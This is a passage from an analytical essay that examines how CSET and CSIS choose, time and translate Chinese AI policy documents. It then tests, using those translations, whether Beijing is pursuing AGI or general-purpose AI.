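### Who chooses the documents

The evidence for biased selection concerns CSIS, not CSET. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, published in the translation journal *Babel*, criticizes how CSIS chose and framed the 335 texts in Interpret: China more than how they were worded. The archive repeatedly shows China as a security competitor or a rising economy, with bursts of attention to Taiwan and military tension. Many of the Chinese texts sound aggrieved and urgent. Faithful translators preserve that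 tone, but an institution's framing can change what readers take from the text.

The finding is plausible, and awkward for a project that promises a "more objective understanding of China". But CSIS picked the 335 texts, and without a sample of those it passed over, a reader can't tell how much of the emphasis on security comes from the editors and how much from the Chinese authors, who may have been just as preoccupied with it.

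CSET's framing can have a similar effect. In the Snapshot on safety standards, CSET says that a May 2024 draft is mainly about stopping AI systems from producing "content the Communist Party finds objectionable". CSET's examples are pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many other governments also object to the first five. CSET could have written, just as accurately, that the draft covers harmful and illegal content and also censors political criticism. The two descriptions would give an American reader different ideas of what Chinese regulators mean by safety. But one sentence in one post can't show a pattern across several hundred translations.

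CSIS explains its choice of texts more fully than CSET does, and it names its funder, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and 23 advisers. Its criteria include whether a text shows the range of debate on a topic and whether its authors meant it as a signal to audiences at home or abroad. Almost any prominent text would meet one of the criteria, so readers can't use them to tell why a particular document is missing.

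CSET has a catalogue that anyone can browse and a public form for requesting translations. Outsiders can use the form to challenge an omission, but they can't learn from it how CSET chooses between requests or how many of its translations came from requests.

CSET's translations are at least varied. They include a Beijing city plan for using AI in industry, the 2019 budget of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and export restrictions that CSET thought would complicate the sale of TikTok to an American buyer. An editor who only wanted to alarm Congress would be unlikely to have chosen the academy's budget. The TikTok example suggests that American news somewhat influences what CSET translates, which is a kind of bias, but different from hostility to China.

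### Late, missing and unpublished texts

A late translation can mislead in much the same way as a missing one. The Snapshot gives dates for five documents, which are enough to calculate the delays.

| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance on generative AI safety | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 35 days |
| Draft national standard based on that guidance | May 17, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | About 6½ months |
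| Guidelines for developing AI standards | July 2, 2024 | October 1, 2025 | About 15 months |
| Draft standard on data labelling | April 3, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | About 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | April 3, 2024 | November 7, 2025 | About 19 months |

Because of the second delay, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had no CSET translation of the May 2024 draft to cite when the paper came out in October 2024. It noted that the draft had dropped a passage on long-term risks. China completed the final standard in April 2025 and made it public two months later. CSET was still translating it in December.

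The two data standards are a worse case. China finalised both in April 2025, about six months before CSET published the drafts in English, and CSET could not find a public copy of the full text of either final version. The drafts are still good evidence of what the standards committee proposed in 2024, but they don't show what it now asks of companies.

Secrecy explains the missing final versions. CSET says that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publishing new standards for months, which CSET can do little about. But Beijing published the drafts in April 2024, so secrecy can't explain the 19-month wait for their translations. Cost and demand may explain it, since CSET pays for translation and editing, and a technical standard on data labelling probably has fewer readers than a Five-Year Plan. CSET published the last three translations in the table within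 six weeks of each other, which looks like an innocent editorial decision to catch up on the subject.

To find what CSET has left out, a reader needs a list that CSET didn't compile. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* indexes 40 official documents on AI governance from 2017 to October 2026. CSET has translated at least three: the February 2024 guidance, the guidelines for AI standards and the AI Plus Opinions. Before calling the others gaps, a reader would have to search CSET's catalogue for each one and then check whether another English version existed. DigiChina and China Law Translate cover some of them. Several entries are diplomatic papers, such as China's positions on military AI and AI ethics, and Beijing often supplies its own English versions of such texts.

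The most important omissions would be domestic documents that nobody has translated. The obvious place to look for them is among the newest entries, which include a May 2026 policy on AI agents, a September plan for AI in the software industry, and October opinions on protecting employment as AI develops.

The index is also incomplete. It includes versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework but not 2.0, and it omits China's deepfake rules and the "AI + Manufacturing" plan, which CSET translated. Critics accuse CSET's readers of treating its translations as a complete set, and readers of the index could make the same mistake.

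CSET's best defence is that others can check its work. For the export catalogue, it merged the July 2025 changes into the full December 2023 text and linked to archived copies of both Chinese originals, so a critic can see what it combined. Those copies don't help a critic judge the documents CSET never chose, but its request form might. A critic who thinks CSET neglects ordinary Chinese domestic policy could request the October employment opinions and see whether CSET translates them. If CSET turned down a run of such requests while still translating every military text, that would be much better evidence of bias than a list of untranslated documents.

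## A test case: do the documents show that China is pursuing AGI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered no good evidence that China's government was racing to acquire it.

The answer matters to AI safety analysts because it affects how cautious the United States can be. If Beijing is racing to build AGI, an American laboratory that slows down to test its systems may be overtaken, and both governments would have a motive to cheat on any agreed limit. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI in factories and hospitals, Washington has more room for caution, and Chinese officials might accept limits on the most dangerous systems because these would barely affect their own plans. Analysts have already based policy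 advice on their answers. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), for example, concludes that China does want AGI, and warns against one-sided restrictions on developing it and against agreements that nobody can verify.

### Two readings of 通用人工智能

Much of the dispute is about the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that is useful for many tasks but need not match people at them. Much of what AI companies already sell fits the second meaning.

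CSET's own staff have disagreed about whether the Chinese term means "AGI". In January 2025 CSET translated *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an article about a prominent Chinese AI scientist. A translator's note explains that CSET translated the term as "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. But in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, and Huey-Meei Chang, its senior specialist on Chinese science, told Kuo that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. They based this on thousands of documents, in which "AGI" often follows the Chinese in brackets. They also traced the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same idea that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, popularised in English as AGI. That shows what Wang meant, but officials may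 use the term without meaning the same thing.

Hannas and Chang had earlier been closer to the translator's view. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues rejected the label "AGI" as too closely tied to human intelligence. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the term to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match, exceed or fall short of human intelligence. By May 2025 they were writing about a race to build AGI, which they defined as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills at most cognitive operations. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an analyst who uses the 2022 evidence to support the 2025 claim is combining two definitions.

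The surrounding text often helps show which meaning the writer intends. Writers who add the English letters "AGI", compare the system with a human being or worry about losing control of it probably mean AGI. Writers more likely mean "general-purpose AI" if they contrast the term with specialised AI, or use it in a passage about industrial applications and cheaper computing.

Both uses appear on a single page of PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) gives the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI". An editor's note describes AGI as on a par with human intelligence, and the article discusses whether people could control it. In an afterword, another writer uses only the Chinese term, to describe the end point of a development that began with specialised AI. The English translator translated the term there as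 "general-purpose AI".

CSET's note could mislead readers of the article it is attached to. The scientist, Song-Chun Zhu, says that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find its own tasks and act on its own values. Zhu's test for such a system is modelled on tests of infant development. The system he describes is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot, so a reader who relied on the translator's default would underestimate Zhu's ambition.

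An official newspaper's definition doesn't settle the matter either. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide 2023) cites the Economic Daily, which defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than a chatbot that only responds to questions, but it doesn't use human ability as a standard.

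### The case that AGI is a state goal

In the 2023 study, CSET's researchers write that the State Council used the 2017 AI plan to announce its intention to create broadly capable AI, "also called" AGI, and saw it as a way to gain a first-mover advantage. But they cite the plan as a whole and do not quote the passage, so a reader has to search for it in the Chinese text or DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) does quote some of the plan's wording, a reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". If that is the best passage, the State Council asked for research on models and theory, which is much weaker than announcing that it would build a machine with human abilities.

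To see whether Chinese scientists were doing the work, the researchers then searched Chinese and English publications from 2018 to 2022 for twelve topics that might lead to general AI, including memory, common-sense reasoning and brain-like chips. After several rounds of selection, they kept 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Chinese scientists were working on every topic, mostly in Beijing. Foreign colleagues helped but did not drive the research, and only 66 papers listed an American affiliation. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

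The papers are good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists work on these problems, but weaker evidence about the government. Perception, pattern recognition and reinforcement learning (training by reward) interest AI researchers everywhere, and the study doesn't compare China with any other country. A similar search of American papers would presumably find all twelve topics too. The study uses papers chosen by hand and excludes thousands on routine applications, so it can't show how much of China's effort goes into advanced AI. It acknowledges that outsiders could not reproduce the selection.

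The study attributes 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total, to five Beijing institutions. This figure also looks too high, because it is the sum of the institutions' separate counts. A paper with authors at two of them is counted twice, and senior scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation often hold posts at the Academy's university, which is also among the five.

The study's better evidence is about institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened under Zhu's direction in 2020 and began hosting a national key laboratory in 2022. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the city government and two national ministries backed the institute, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. So parts of the Chinese state are paying for research aimed at something like AGI, whatever the term means elsewhere.

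*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) goes further and calls AGI China's "national goal". It describes two projects in Wuhan. In one, the Institute of Automation and Huawei supply AI to local industry. In the other, an institute linked to Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a model of city life meant to help officials manage crowds and test policies. The developers believe that AI will become more general by learning from real surroundings, an approach known as embodiment. In January 2025, China's main science funding body included this kind of simulation work in its guide for AGI research.

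If the developers are right that spreading AI through a city is a route to AGI, analysts can't treat adoption policies as evidence that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But this also makes it hard to test whether China is pursuing AGI, because a government that only wanted efficient factories and closer supervision of its citizens could have approved both projects. Much of the evidence that the projects are meant to produce AGI comes from the scientists running them, who have a reason to promise their funders a great deal.

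In the Jamestown article, Matthew Johnson argues from policy documents that AGI has gone from an implicit aim to an explicit one since 2017. Johnson's best examples are local. In 2023 the Beijing city government published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including through brain-inspired systems, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed several subfields of AGI. Other examples are better read as being about general-purpose AI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui province held competitions with 通用人工智能 in their titles, but companies competed with AI applications. Anhui also offered subsidies to winners who set up there.

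Johnson's argument is weakest on the central government. Xi Jinping did not use the term for AGI at a 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, but Johnson says that his speech presupposed AGI ambitions. Johnson also treats Xi's April 2025 call to "win the advantage" in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although the Chinese words are part of the slogan that Johnston found in texts on many unrelated subjects. Johnson reads the AI Plus Opinions as a plan for "applied AGI" because they promote agents and large models. The translator of Rong and Hu similarly criticizes Johnson's article for not dealing properly with the ambiguity of the term.

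Johnson leaves out a stronger piece of evidence. In April 2023 the official summary of a Politburo meeting said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and to preventing risks. Heide identifies this as the first such statement from the Politburo. It came five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Beijing city government then planned to give developers of large models more computing power and data. The leaders were probably responding to models like the one behind ChatGPT. They wanted China to have such models, but the statement doesn't show whether they expected those models to lead to AGI.

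### The opposing case, and what silence can prove

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on China in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". According to Chan, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. The testimony links to DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan and CSET's translation of the AI Plus Opinions. The CSET researchers cite the same 2017 plan for the opposite conclusion.

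The two translations strongly support Chan's claim that China is promoting applications of AI, since both policies are full of them. The claim that China isn't pursuing AGI needs more evidence, because a government can do both. Chan also says that China's approach results partly from a shortage of advanced chips and capital. That matters to anyone hoping to agree on limits, because a government that stays out of a race for lack of resources, rather than out of conviction, may join when it gets more chips.

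An omission from a document is informative when its writers had a reason to mention the subject. The State Council wrote the AI Plus Opinions to tell every province and ministry to adopt AI, so it had little reason to describe a programme for a few laboratories, and good reason to leave it out if it was secret. But the Opinions also cover research and, according to CSET's summary, support work on various paths in AI. AGI would have fitted there if the leaders had wanted the whole bureaucracy to treat it as a priority. Its omission is fair evidence that they did not want this, though it does little to show that no AGI work exists.

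In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan considers whether the focus on applications could be a smoke screen for an AGI effort, a possibility the analyst Julian Gewirtz had raised. Sheehan accepts that this can't be ruled out, but argues that a plan like AI Plus will be the Party's biggest push in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips, talent and officials' energy. A government that secretly cared most about AGI would be misdirecting those resources to maintain a disguise.

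This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much the plan leads officials and companies to do. Sheehan also reports that many local governments are short of cash and that investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. If officials respond to AI Plus mostly with speeches, using the plan as a disguise would take few resources.

Military work is the largest gap in the public record. Rong and Hu, of China's National Defense University, write that the armed forces must treat AGI as a priority in future operations and guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. Their article shows that at least some senior military thinkers take AGI seriously in the strong sense. But it is an opinion article that does not commit the armed forces to anything, and its translator found no visible follow-up, because Chinese military writing on AI then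 turned to practical matters. A complete English translation took more than a year to appear, on the forum LessWrong. Until then, an analyst who read only English could easily have thought that Chinese officers did not write about AGI.

### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, both sides had a new text to interpret, the 15th Five-Year Plan. After encouraging innovation in agents, robots and other kinds of AI, the plan adds a 12-character clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Several English versions of this clause appeared.

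| Version | English wording | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Post on LessWrong | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | Open |
| Johanna Costigan, for DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" | General-purpose AI |
| Paul Triolo, for DigiChina | To "explore" the development of "artificial general intelligence" | AGI |

Costigan and Triolo both commented in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, so a reader could find both meanings on one page. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, the 2017 AI plan did not mention AGI, contrary to what CSET's researchers say. CSET translated the Party's earlier Proposal but does not appear to have translated the Five-Year Plan itself,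 so there is no CSET wording to compare.

In all three versions, the drafters tell officials to "explore" paths. They set no date, budget or measure of success. Costigan points out that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, did not mention the subject, and infers that Beijing sees it as worthwhile but distant. This seems the most natural reading under either translation, because even if the term means "AGI", the drafters only told officials to explore it.

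The LessWrong post had a bolder title, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Its writer thought the plan's drafters probably did not understand AGI, because they gave such an important invention less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The writer still found the clause concerning. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and linked to an article arguing for "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The writer agreed that this changed things.

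The writer later made a different argument, that the same words would commit more resources in a Five-Year Plan than in the 2017 plan, because a Five-Year Plan sets the country's main priorities and usually affects which provincial leaders win promotion. This is a fair point about status, but a provincial leader can meet an instruction to explore by opening a small research centre. The commenter replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a machine translation could not settle it, and expected misunderstandings in both directions. Their brief exchange got further than some longer publications because they considered the meaning of the term separately from the authority of the document.

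### Evidence outside the policy texts

Spending is one way to test the two readings. If China's leaders believed AGI was close and would decide the contest with the United States, they would probably give a few laboratories enormous sums. Chan reported in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Robots and other embodied AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. None of this looks like a crash programme for AGI, but public figures are incomplete. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly what China spends, and estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of state spending on reaching AGI may go to alternatives to large models. That estimate assumes the spending is meant for AGI, which is the point in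 dispute.

The evidence on computing power is similar. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Triolo and Kendra Schaefer explain in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan proposes looking into very large computing clusters, which could train the most advanced models, but also sharing existing capacity and making it cheaper for small firms. Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but for making chips, which would be useful for either aim. Who gets the chips will be more revealing. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and if the government directed most of them to one or two training centres, it would be much more likely that China is pursuing AGI. This test would miss an AGI effort based on Zhu's approach,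 which is supposed to need less data and computing power.

The procurement evidence so far points to applications rather than AGI, since the army's purchase requests were mostly for small, quick projects. CSET's collection of research papers stops in 2022, before the boom in large models. A newer search that included American papers for comparison and separated state-funded work from the rest would be a much better test.

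Companies' stated aims are the clearest evidence of interest in AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The government may end up funding these aims, though they are not its own. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, notes in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. A company could use that freedom to work on AGI even if no official has made it a national goal.

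Beijing's treatment of open models may be the best sign of what it believes about AGI. A government that expected AGI to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let companies give away their best models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories at Shanghai's 2026 AI conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Under the export controls Beijing proposed in October, licences for open releases would still be almost automatic. If officials began refusing those licences for the most capable models, that would suggest they had come to consider such models too valuable or too dangerous to share.
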